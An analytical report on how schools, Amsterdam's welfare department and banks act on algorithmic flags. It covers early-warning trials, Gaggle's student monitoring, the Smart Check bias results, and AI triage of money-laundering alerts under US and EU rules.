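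Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017), in *Getting students on track for graduation*, tested EWIMS in the 2014–15 school year. They randomly assigned 37 high schools in three Midwestern states to use it and 36 to carry on as usual. The study covered 37,671 students in their first or second year of high school.

| Share of students after one year | EWIMS schools | Other schools | Statistically significant? |
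| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed at least 10% of school time | 10% | 14% | Yes |
| Failed one or more courses | 21% | 26% | Yes |
| Low grade point average (2.0 or below) | 17% | 19% | No |
| Suspended at least once | 9% | 9% | No |
| Too few credits to graduate in four years | 14% | 14% | No |

Among the 18,634 students in the EWIMS schools, these differences amount to roughly 750 fewer chronically absent students and 930 fewer who failed a course. Average grades were also slightly higher, at 2.98 against 2.87, when the researchers compared all grades instead of only counting students below 2.0.

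The schools achieved this while following very little of the procedure. Only two schools carried out the whole model at a moderate or high level, and eight stopped using it during the year, according to *Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System*, a summary by REL Midwest, the federally funded centre that ran the study. Schools had trouble importing data, lost trained staff, and were short of staff time.

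It is unclear why the absences and failures fell. The EWIMS schools did not review data more often than the others or offer more kinds of help, but they were more likely to report having an early warning system and a dedicated team for at-risk students. One possible explanation is that giving particular people the job of noticing struggling students was enough to get some of them back to class, but the trial did not test the parts of the procedure separately. It also lasted only a year, so it can't show whether more students graduated. Students who miss school and fail courses are more likely to drop out, but reducing absences and failures may not reduce dropout by as much as that link suggests. According to Perdomo and colleagues' summary, a later two-year trial in 41 schools reached similar conclusions.

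The American Institutes for Research, which held the contract for the trial, still promotes the procedure. Its *High School EWIMS Implementation Guide* (2024) calls the procedure "evidence-based" and cites the trial. The trial supports that description for attendance and course failure after one year, but it provides no evidence on graduation, which the guide also mentions as a goal.

The two evaluations don't show whether a detailed score or a detailed procedure works better. The trial compared schools with and without a system, while the Wisconsin study compared students on either side of a cutoff within the same system. The trial's results are firmer, though, and its tool used warning signs that a teacher could work out from an attendance register and a report card.

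### Alerts and messages that software passes to staff

DEWS and EWIMS use records that change slowly, while newer systems read what students write and decide within minutes whether to involve a person. Schools use one such system, Gaggle, to scan the emails, documents and chats in students' accounts for signs that they may hurt themselves or others. Its maker says that trained safety staff check whether each flag is a false positive before reporting it to the school, according to an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did.

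*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, reports a rare measure of how well this works. Gaggle alerted the district of Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 prompted by homework. A precision of about one in three would be respectable for a rare danger, but Gaggle says its staff had already checked the alerts. Reviewers outside the school see the text of an essay but may not know it is an assignment, so their check adds little information.

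Gaggle wrongly flagged photographs by students in a photography class as nudity and deleted them from the students' school accounts before anyone reviewed the case. The school then called the students to the principal's office, and they could prove the mistake only if they had copies on their own devices. The district later changed the settings to reduce false alerts.

School officials say Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and one board member described the monitoring as a trade "for the greater good". If even a few of those alerts prevented a death, 800 false ones may be justified. The figures don't show how many students in danger Gaggle missed, or how many of those it found teachers would have noticed anyway. Current and former students sued the district in federal court in the summer of 2025, alleging "drag-net searches" of all students without suspicion.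 District leaders declined to comment on the case, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*.

The harm from an alert also depends on who it is passed to. In Tennessee in 2023, a 13-year-old girl made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in a chat on her school account. Gaggle's software flagged it, and police arrested her that morning. Her mother says officers strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. State law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the product is intended to help schools step in before a problem becomes a police matter, and that the school had not used it that way. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations for mental health evaluation.

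California State University, Northridge, has a clearer rule for handing students over to staff, though its students ask easier questions. Its chatbot, CSUNny, texts students reminders about deadlines and answers their replies. The software tries to match each question to a bank of answers that staff have approved (Mata, Russell and Page, 2026, *Scaling student support with conversational artificial intelligence*). If its confidence in the match is too low, it passes the question to a human administrator, whose answer is then added to the bank. The chatbot does not write its own text, so it cannot invent a policy. It can, however, match a question to the wrong answer with high confidence, and then the question does not go to staff.

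The researchers randomly assigned 4,361 students who entered in 2018 and 2019 to get the messages and 4,347 not to. After one reminder to students who had not registered for classes, those who got the text were 34 percentage points more likely to enrol by mid-August. By mid-September the difference was only 2 points, so the reminder mostly led students to enrol earlier than they otherwise would have. Over four years the chatbot had no detectable effect on grades or on whether students stayed or graduated. These results are for the whole messaging service, and the trial did not measure how often the software's own answers were wrong.

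### Use case, escalation and ownership in the four systems

| System | Use case | Escalation | Ownership |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DEWS | Written: a prompt for a closer look at a student | Advice to act on high-risk students first, with no required next step | DPI ran the model; each school decided whether anyone would respond |
| EWIMS | Written: find students who are off track and match them to help | Warning sign, then team review, then help, then a check on progress | A school team with defined roles, though few schools carried it all out |
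| Gaggle in Lawrence | Find signs of self-harm or violence | Vendor's staff review a flag, then alert the school | The vendor decides what to pass on; the district decides what to do about it |
| CSUNny | Send reminders and answer routine questions | Low confidence sends the question to an administrator | The registrar's office, jointly with undergraduate studies |

DEWS had a sensible use case and a reasonable order of priority, but no one was responsible for the decision at the point where help should have started. EWIMS fixed this in its first step. Mata and colleagues concluded that having a central office in charge was essential to keeping the university's chatbot going. The drawback was that the office depended on other departments for the data it needed to choose whom to text. Targeted messages fell from about 36% of the total in the first year to 6% in the last.

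The four systems also differ in what they recorded. DPI could see which districts logged in but had no statewide record of which students got help, so the evaluators had to look for signs of it in graduation rates years later. Under EWIMS, schools are supposed to track the help each student receives. If more schools had done so, such a search would have been unnecessary. Companies that sell monitoring software usually don't disclose their false alarm rates, according to Lurye. The public knows the rate in Lawrence because the district recorded how each alert turned out and had to release that record under a public records request.

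## Amsterdam's Smart Check: flagging welfare applications for investigation

In 2019 Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check, a model to flag benefit applications that deserved investigation. In 2023 the department tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, could not show that it was fair to applicants, and dropped it.

Outsiders know an unusual amount about this case because the city disclosed the model to journalists. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so its staff ran the journalists' tests on the real data and sent back the totals. Three news organisations published the results together in June 2025. The main article, Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), also appeared in MIT Technology Review. The data analysis is in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build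 an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

### What a flag led to

A flag on a welfare application in Amsterdam led to an investigation, whereas Wisconsin's warnings were meant to get students help. Ordinarily, a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to the enforcement department. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit the home unannounced, and payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator.

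The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find a real problem in a larger share of them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the main aim as preventing such debts rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible.

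The city set out the procedure in the government's public register of algorithms, under the machine-translated title Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*. Smart Check labelled every application as worthy of investigation or not. If it flagged one, three people were supposed to handle it:

1. An enforcement employee checked whether the application really deserved an investigation.
2. If it did, a second enforcement employee investigated and wrote an opinion.
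3. An employee of the income support department made the final decision.

Income support staff handled the unflagged applications and could still send one to enforcement. The model showed which data had led to a label, and the city trained staff and gave them written instructions to guard against automation bias. As designed, this procedure is much better than a hiring manager glancing at a page of files marked red. The software took over selecting whom to investigate, but people still carried out the investigations and made the decisions.

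The register publicly described the pilot and the data it used, but it does not mention any notice to individual applicants. An applicant who had to hand over bank statements may not have known that a score was the reason.

### How the model worked

Smart Check used 15 features, including past benefits, assets, income, housing situation and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age. It also left out postcodes, because they can stand in for ethnicity.

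The model was an explainable boosting machine, which scores each feature separately and adds up the scores, so staff can see how much each feature contributed. In *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, an article in a Dutch law journal, Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) point out that the way the model arrives at each score is still opaque. An official could tell an applicant that their housing situation had raised the total, but could justify the size of the increase only in statistical terms. Meuwese and her co-authors also found no explanation of why the city had chosen machine learning over written rules, which would have been easier to explain.

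The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so it learned which applications staff had judged worth investigating. The city admitted that "worth investigating" was open to interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab, a University of Amsterdam researcher whose lab the city consulted, warned that a model trained on past decisions would learn past biases. If caseworkers had been wrong more often about one ethnic group, the model could predict that this group cheats more.

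The training data also contained a far higher share of problem cases than live applications would. Staff had labelled more than half of the past investigations as worthwhile, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. The city flagged applications that scored above 0.56, but flags are less often right where problems are rarer, so a score that indicated a likely problem in the training data was much weaker evidence of one in a live application.

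### Which groups the model wrongly flagged

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then re-investigated those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also checked whom its caseworkers had wrongly flagged. Few organisations do this before they introduce a model.

| Who or what chose the applications | Groups more likely to be wrongly flagged |
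| --- | --- |
| Caseworkers | Women; Dutch nationals |
| First model | Men (14% more likely than women); non-Dutch nationals (30% more likely than Dutch nationals); people with a non-Western nationality (almost twice as likely as those with a Western one) |
| Corrected model, in testing | Men, as before; parents by a wider margin than before; almost no gap between Western and non-Western nationalities |
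| Corrected model, in the live pilot | Women (22% more likely than men); Dutch nationals; parents |

The city's correction was reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. Among the cases that had deserved investigation, the city gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one, and it did the reverse among the cases that had not deserved it. This weakened the link the model had learned between problems and characteristics that non-Western applicants tended to share.

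Changing the weights can change the score for every feature, and a feature such as housing situation is related to being a parent as well as to being a migrant. That probably explains why the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew as the nationality gap closed. The city did not notice because its bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom who was advising the city, had warned of a similar problem in a letter to officials, writing that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular postcodes.

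### Which kind of fairness

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalize the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. In the table below, the first two columns of figures are for the first model and come from Lighthouse Reports. The last column shows an invented correction that, for every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, removes 40 wrong flags and 30 right ones.

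| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Non-Dutch, after the invented correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the group flagged | 35% | 53% | 46% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged (the city's choice) | 13.7% | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Share flagged among people with nothing to investigate | 26% | 44% | 34% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% | 30% |

The correction makes the two groups equal on the city's measure. But among applicants with nothing to investigate, non-Dutch applicants are still more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones, at 34% against 26%. Flags on Dutch applicants were already more likely to be wrong, and the correction widens that gap from about 6 percentage points to 10. Lighthouse Reports found that the city's real correction also widened this gap substantially.

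As with Wisconsin's dropout flags, the measures conflict because the recorded problem is more common in one group than in the other. The figures imply that staff judged 47% of Dutch applications and 60% of non-Dutch applications in this data worth investigating. The conflict would disappear only if the model were perfect or both groups had the same rate of recorded problems.

The invented correction narrows three of the four gaps, so Lighthouse Reports is a little too gloomy in comparing the effort to a game of whack-a-mole. A city can make a model fairer on most measures, but someone has to decide which remaining gap is acceptable. Amsterdam passed over the share of wrong flags because it thought that measure was mainly about efficiency. There is also a case for using it, because an official who sees the same label on two applications should be able to trust it equally in both cases.

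None of these measures can detect bias in the labels. If staff were too quick to find problems in applications from non-Dutch people, some flags counted as correct were wrong, and the model would look fairer than it was.

### What the pilot found

In testing, the corrected model treated Western and non-Western applicants almost equally, and it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in the city's internal tests. The city then piloted it on live applications between April and August 2023, although Lighthouse Reports dates the start to June.

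The results of the pilot are disputed. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model mostly led to more investigations, and the chance that an investigation found a problem hardly changed. Its analysis does not give the number of flags. The city reported on its research site, Openresearch.amsterdam, that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, that false positives fell, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

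A side-by-side comparison might have settled this, but Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so both accounts have to compare it with the caseworkers' earlier results. Lighthouse Reports' account is more convincing on effectiveness, because Lighthouse Reports explains its method and its findings fit what one would expect from a threshold set on unrepresentative data. Raising the threshold would have been an easy way to reduce the number of flags.

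The city's word "inconclusive" is more defensible for the findings on bias. Suppose that 800 women and 800 men applied and the model wrongly flagged 160 of them. A 22% gap would then mean 88 women and 72 men, and an unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. The true number of wrong flags may have been higher or lower, but a pilot of this size could easily be too small to show whether the model was biased.

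The harm from a wrong flag also depended on whether the first of the three employees sent it back. If so, the applicant suffered little more than a delay; otherwise, investigators asked for their bank statements. Neither account reports how often this check reversed the model. That figure would also have been the best evidence of whether the human review worked.

### Who stopped it, and on what evidence

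Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman (a member of the city's executive) in charge of social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he had decided to stop the pilot. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, and others on the project wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, but they agreed that they could not rule out that the model discriminated.

That was enough to end the project, because the city could continue only if it could prevent unintended discrimination with certainty, according to Openresearch.amsterdam. This condition put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to use the model. If the city had instead required proof of discrimination before stopping, the same results could have justified another year. Taken literally, the condition was impossible to meet, because no pilot can establish with certainty that a model does not discriminate.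 It also included no numbers, so the city had not agreed on how large a gap was acceptable or how many applications it needed to test.

Early in November, de Zwart had also advised the city and the council to stop. He argued that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it to be useful enough to justify that risk. His second reason is important because a biased model that saved many people from needless investigations would have been harder to judge.

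Several other things made the decision easier. The pilot had an end date, and caseworkers could take the work back immediately. The city was measuring wrong flags by group, so it had results to act on. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte, a modest sum to write off. Groot Wassink was also answerable to the council for the outcome and had less of a stake in the model than its builders. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot with a heavily biased algorithm, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also mentions growing political pressure. The childcare benefits scandal was still recent. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants,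 and the cabinet resigned over it in 2021.

Council members learned of the pilot only in March 2023, after years of work and in the month it was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it. After the alderman's decision, two parties asked for a technical session on the model, and the council agreed to the cancellation in April 2024.

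### The people who said no first

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and Deloitte had all approved the project. In late 2021, city staff presented the model to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and their representatives. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It objected that year of birth was a discriminatory risk factor, that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without democratic control, and that processing everyone's data was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

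The city removed age and some other variables, and went ahead. De Koning thought the committee as a whole would never have agreed, because its members feared another scandal. But the committee's objection about proportionality did not depend on how biased the model was, so removing variables could not address it. The committee could only advise, and the pilot began about a year later. Openresearch.amsterdam presents the episode as a success for citizen participation. The committee improved the model, but the city stopped the pilot only after it had its own results and an alderman unwilling to defend them. The city discontinued the committee in 2024.

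### What the critics still objected to

Stopping the model sent the work back to caseworkers, whom the city's analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, found this hard to accept because many of de Zwart's concerns applied to the caseworkers too. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why AI should have to meet a higher standard than people. One possible reason is that a model applies the same error to every application, while caseworkers differ from one another, but this doesn't justify leaving the caseworkers' known bias in place.

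Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said that recipients had always called the old process discriminatory. In October 2020, the city replied to the council's request to explain how it prevented bias in handling welfare applications (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2020). The city later promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by the time of the 2025 investigation.

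Random checks would help with this, because they show how often problems occur among people whom neither the software nor a caseworker suspects. A commission that included the ombudsman for the Amsterdam region (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) advised on a similar model in Rotterdam. According to a summary by Meuwese and colleagues, the commission accepted such profiling under strict conditions and preferred to combine it with profiles written by staff and with random samples. Meuwese and both colleagues have ties to the foundation that published the advice.

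De Zwart went further and doubted that a city should use past data at all to judge how its residents will behave. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Bits of Freedom's *AVG Onderzoek* (2025), a review of algorithms in Dutch cities, calls on cities to ask whether an algorithm is necessary before introducing it, even in a supporting role. It also calls for a compulsory register and published impact assessments. Smart Check was in the register and had gone through several assessments, so these two rules alone would not have prevented the pilot. Asking whether the algorithm was necessary might have prevented it, if the council had been able to vote on that question in 2019.

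Amsterdam still uses algorithms. In a letter to its audit office a few weeks before the cancellation, Gemeente Amsterdam (2023) wrote that doing without them was neither possible nor desirable. According to Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*, the city has used a program since July 2025 to identify requests for tax relief that qualify, and staff make the final decision. This is closer to what de Zwart had in mind because it selects people to receive a benefit. However, the program considers only people who have applied, and eligible applicants it misses could still lose out if staff rely on it.

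The Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but does not report what the pilot found. It still includes the claims that the model is better than staff at judging which applications deserve investigation and that it treats groups more equally.

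## Money-laundering alerts in banks: from automated flag to official report

Banks had a procedure for handling computer-generated flags long before they used AI. Criminals move money through bank accounts, so governments require banks to watch for suspicious payments and report them. In the United States this duty comes from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) administers. A 1992 law let the Treasury set minimum standards for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes, often called the "four pillars": internal policies and controls, a designated compliance officer, staff training, and independent testing. Congress made these programmes mandatory in 2001, according to FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), a proposal to reform them. A bank that adds AI to this work therefore already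 has a responsible officer and a legal deadline for reporting.

### One alert

Suppose a student in the United States receives eight transfers from strangers, $9,000 in all, and sends most of the money on within two days. Money mules, whose accounts criminals use to pass on stolen money, behave in much the same way. The bank's monitoring system raises an alert under its rule about payments from new senders.

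An analyst first looks at the account and either closes the alert or passes it to an investigator. If the student was collecting deposits for a group trip, a matching payment to a travel company could be enough to close the alert. If the money went to an unknown account abroad, the investigator would look into the senders and the student's history, and might ask her what the payments were for. Banks organise these steps differently, and in a small bank one person may do both jobs.

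*Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a section of the US federal regulations (eCFR), requires a bank to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) on transactions totalling at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that they involve illegal funds, evade the Bank Secrecy Act's requirements or have no apparent lawful purpose. The last ground applies only if the bank has examined the facts and knows of no reasonable explanation. The bank needs only a suspicion, and the authorities determine whether anyone committed a crime.

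The compliance officer runs the programme and typically makes the final decision on whether to file a report. The bank has 30 calendar days to file after it first detects the facts, or up to 60 if it has not identified a suspect. If the laundering is continuing, the bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately. When suspicious activity continues after the first report, the bank can follow a timeline from NCUA (2025), the regulator of US credit unions: a first report on day 30, a further 90 days of activity ending on day 120, and a second report on day 150.

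Filing a report does not close the student's account. The bank decides separately whether to restrict the account, close it or leave it alone. This decision affects her more directly, because she will notice a frozen card but should never find out about the report.

### Deadlines, records and personal duties

The European Union's version of this procedure is in *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), which will apply to banks in every member state from 10 July 2027. Until then, banks follow national laws based on earlier EU directives.

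| | US reporting rule | EU regulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What a bank must report | Suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more | Suspicious transactions of any size |
| Deadline | 30 calendar days, or up to 60 without a suspect | "Promptly"; five working days to answer the authorities' questions |
| The payment itself | No hold | Bank holds it until it has reported, and can then proceed if it hears nothing for three working days |
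| Who sends the report | The bank | The bank's compliance officer |
| Record of a decision not to report | None required | Required |
| How long the bank keeps records | Five years from filing | Five years from the end of the customer relationship |

In the US, the bank must file the suspicious activity report, and the bank and all its directors, officers, employees and agents must keep it secret. Anyone who receives a subpoena for a report must refuse to produce it and tell FinCEN about the request. In the EU, the compliance officer must personally send the report, and the regulation protects the officer and other staff from retaliation for reporting.

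Both systems shield banks and their staff from liability for reporting, while failing to report can be expensive. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations of the Bank Secrecy Act, its largest such penalty against a securities broker, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). A bank in doubt therefore has good reason to report, even if many of its reports concern innocent people.

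The rules on records matter most for AI. NCUA states that US law does not require an institution to document a decision not to file a report. The EU regulation requires something close to a full decision record, covering the information considered and the result of each assessment, even if the bank files no report. If software closes an alert in the EU, the safest reading is that the bank must be able to show what information the software used.

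### Ranking alerts

Machine learning can replace or supplement fixed rules by estimating how likely each account is to be involved in laundering, so that analysts can start with the most likely ones. Banks rarely publish how this works in practice, but staff at OCBC, a Singapore bank, describe their own system in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Their model looks for money mules using 280 measures of each customer's account and activity. It scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and three analysts review about 100 of them.

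| | Fixed rules | AI model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alerts a month | 211 | 302 |
| Share that analysts confirmed as mules | 61% | 89% |
| Confirmed mules (calculated) | about 129 | about 269 |
| False positives (calculated) | about 82 | about 33 |

If these figures are right, the bank found twice as many mules while wrongly investigating fewer than half as many people. The three analysts also had time to do the job, since 100 cases a week left them more than an hour for each.

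The results cover one month at one bank, and the counts are rough, since Zhang and colleagues give 302 alerts a month in one place and 100 reviewed cases a week in another. A bigger problem is that the analysts who confirmed the cases had seen the model's score and its explanation. If automation bias made them more willing to confirm, some of the 89% reflects analysts deferring to the model. The bank could test this by giving some cases to analysts without the score.

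The missed cases are harder to count. In a test on past cases, the model scored about one in five true mules below the 0.8 threshold, so analysts would not have received alerts for them. Zhang and colleagues accepted this because a lower threshold would have produced more alerts than the team could handle. But the test used only cases that somebody had already reviewed. Most accounts never get a review, and the test leaves out any mules among them, so the real share of missed cases could be much higher.

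Age influenced the scores more than any other input, and older customers were more likely to get a high score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that criminals may find it easier to recruit older people. That may be a real pattern, but using age in the scores makes an innocent older customer more likely to be investigated. Amsterdam removed age from Smart Check after benefit recipients objected to it. OCBC left out gender and ethnicity but kept age and country of residence, which it says need regular review.

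### How to read claims about false positives

Other published results vary widely. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025), a research overview, cites one study with false positives below 3%, compared with more than 95% for rule-based systems. In another study it cites, the number of alerts fell by only 5.4%, with no loss in detection of suspicious activity.

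The two percentages in the first comparison may measure different things, so they may not show as dramatic an improvement as they seem to. "False positives" can mean the share of innocent cases that a tool flags, or the share of its flags that are wrong. If only one case in 1,000 is suspicious, a tool that catches 90% of those and flags 3% of the rest is wrong in about 97% of its alerts, so both percentages could describe the same tool. A bank comparing products should ask vendors for the share of alerts that investigators confirmed and the share of known cases that the tool missed. OCBC's old rules were already right 61% of the time, which suggests that its search for mules was an easier task than general monitoring.

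The savings can still be real. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) describes a scenario with hypothetical payment volumes in which fixed rules would produce about 533,000 alerts a day. No team could read them all, so analysts would have to pick cases more or less arbitrarily. A machine-learning model would produce about 255 a day, enough work for 12 to 14 analysts at 20 minutes an alert. The paper adds that such a model does not find most laundering. The rest has to be found through tips, information from other institutions, and audits.

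### Closing alerts without a reader

A bank can also let software close low-scoring alerts. This saves the most work, but it is also where errors are hardest to notice. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a research review, cites a 2020 study of a model that the Norwegian bank DNB tested. The model cut manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of suspicious cases.

Whether missing the other 20% is acceptable depends on how the bank uses the time it saves. If analysts leave half the alerts unread and investigate the rest properly, the bank may catch more laundering than it would with a tired team skimming every alert. If the bank instead cuts the team in half, it accepts some missed cases in return for lower costs, and the compliance officer should have to approve that explicitly.

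### When a language model writes up the case

Analysts at OCBC found the model's scores hard to use at first. The bank showed them charts of how much each input had raised or lowered a score, and the charts took time to read. It now gives the ten most influential inputs to a language model, which writes a short explanation of why the account looks suspicious. The analysts said this reduced their effort, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether it made the analysts' decisions faster or better.

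Independent evaluators rated the quality of explanations by three language models for 20 alerts, without knowing which model had written which. The model the bank chose scored 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy but only 2.9 for completeness. The models sometimes overstated how much an input mattered, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misread the ratio of money coming in to money going out.

All 20 alerts concerned confirmed mules, so the test did not measure how the explanations affect an analyst when the customer is innocent. The bank's template covers red flags, the reasons for them and the supporting evidence. For the student, it could produce a fluent, accurate account of eight transfers from strangers that leaves out the travel company. An analyst who reads this account first may find it harder to think of the trip.

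In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* ("AML" is anti-money-laundering), Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) propose a design that deals with this better. The language model must cite evidence for each statement and list separately what contradicts the suspicion and what is missing. The system then changes a small detail of the case and checks whether the recommendation and the reasons change sensibly. For example, if the student's money went to a travel company instead of an account abroad, the recommendation should become less severe. If it doesn't, the stated reasons are probably not the real ones.

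These checks would matter more if AI agents collected the evidence and drafted the report to the authorities. An invented detail would reach investigators in the bank's name, and the customer, who would never see the report, could not correct it. OCBC's explanations are for its own analysts, who make the final decisions, but the evaluators also rated whether an analyst could paste the text into a write-up without rewording it. Such text can enter the official record unchecked.

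### The bunq ruling

A Dutch tribunal has considered how far a bank may choose its own technology for these checks. The online bank bunq used AI and other technology to check customers and monitor their payments. Banks have to establish what a new customer wants an account for, and De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, insisted that bunq ask each one explicitly, according to the Dutch technology publication Computable. In 2019 the central bank formally instructed bunq to change its methods, and bunq took the case to court.

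On 18 October 2022, the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such cases, ruled that the central bank had not proved that bunq's screening method broke the law. Silicon Canals' *Amsterdam's bunq wins AML appeal against DNB* quotes the tribunal as saying that the central bank had also not made clear why bunq should ask certain business customers extra questions. The complaint about how bunq monitored those customers' transactions therefore failed as well.

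bunq lost on other points. In DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022), the central bank lists the breaches that the tribunal upheld. bunq had not properly investigated where customers' money came from, established who ultimately owned the companies it served, or followed the stricter rules for politically exposed persons, such as senior politicians, who carry a higher risk of corruption.

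Computable fairly reported that bunq had largely won and could use machine learning against money laundering. The tribunal found that the supervisor had not proved its case, but it did not certify that bunq's software worked. The law required bunq to establish the purpose of an account and left it some choice of method, so a supervisor that preferred a questionnaire had to show why the bank's own method fell short. That protects banks that try something new, but it gives less protection to a bank that cannot show evidence for its method, and none to one that skips an investigation the law requires. The central bank later fined bunq for insufficient customer checks and rejected its objection in October 2025. bunq appealed the following month, according to DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence*.

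### Where EU law requires a person

The 2024 EU regulation settles part of this question in Article 76(5). Banks and other covered businesses may make decisions by automated processes, including AI, on three conditions:

- The system uses only data that the business obtained through its customer checks under the regulation.
- Certain decisions are subject to "meaningful human intervention to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness of such a decision".
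- The customer can get an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a report of suspicion.

The second condition covers decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, and to make the checks on a customer stricter or lighter. It does not mention ranking or closing alerts. On this wording, a bank could let software close the student's alert with no human involved, but a person would have to intervene before the bank closed her account.

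Requiring a person makes sense where a decision can harm the customer, but the list leaves out decisions that harm others. If software wrongly closes an alert about a real money mule, the fraud victims lose their money, and they have no part in the decision. Article 76 also does not define "meaningful", so a bank would do well to apply a test like the ICO's.

### What US supervisors say

US supervisors are encouraging banks to use AI. FinCEN published its reform proposal in April 2026, three banking regulators made matching proposals, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. The rules would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issues a final version. They would have supervisors focus on "significant or systemic" failures rather than isolated or technical ones.

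Under the proposal, a bank that experiments responsibly with new technology would face no extra risk of enforcement action just for using it (Morrison Foerster, 2026). FinCEN would not require any particular technology. It would also treat the use of innovative tools such as AI as a mitigating factor when deciding on enforcement (Jones Day, *Modernizing AML/CFT*, 2026). The proposal refers to "demonstrable outputs" that show a programme is effective, so buying a product should not be enough to earn this credit.

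The Treasury Secretary has criticised supervisors for a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation", and banks have a fair complaint if they spend their time documenting trivial cases. But a bank that lets software close alerts needs better records than before, because there is no analyst to ask why an alert was closed. A bank could comply with every US reporting rule and still be unable to explain why it closed the student's alert.

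### Customers who may not know

Notice and appeal work badly in this field because the law requires secrecy. A launderer who learned of a report could move the money or destroy evidence, so US rules forbid a bank to reveal a suspicious activity report (SAR) or anything that would show that one exists. The EU regulation goes further and forbids a bank to tell customers that it is assessing, or has assessed, their transactions for suspicion.

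The student is therefore worse off than a rejected job applicant. Mobley at least knew that employers had turned him down, and could sue. The student cannot challenge a report she does not know about, and if she found out, US law would protect the bank from liability for making it. She can complain if the bank closes her account, but the bank may be unable to tell her the real reason.

US agencies have tried to reduce this secrecy. The *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers*, issued by FinCEN and four banking regulators on 2 September 2026, clarified what banks may say. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the law keeps the report confidential, but banks may discuss the underlying facts and transactions. A bank may tell a customer that it has restricted or closed an account because of possible fraud, and may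 ask about the purpose of a payment or the source of the money. Being asked helps the student more than a right of appeal would, because she can mention the trip before the bank decides anything.

If a European bank makes an automated decision to close an account because of a suspicion, Article 76 will entitle the customer to an explanation, while Article 73 will prohibit the bank from disclosing the assessment behind the decision. The bank may be able to explain the closure using facts that do not reveal the assessment, but some explanations will probably be too vague to challenge. An independent reviewer inside the bank who can see the whole file would partly substitute for the customer's own objection.

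### Finding the alerts that software wrongly closed

An innocent customer will complain if the bank freezes their account, but nobody complains when the bank wrongly closes an alert. The launderer has no reason to, and the victims do not know that the alert existed. The bank can find these errors only by investigating a sample of closed alerts as if they were open.

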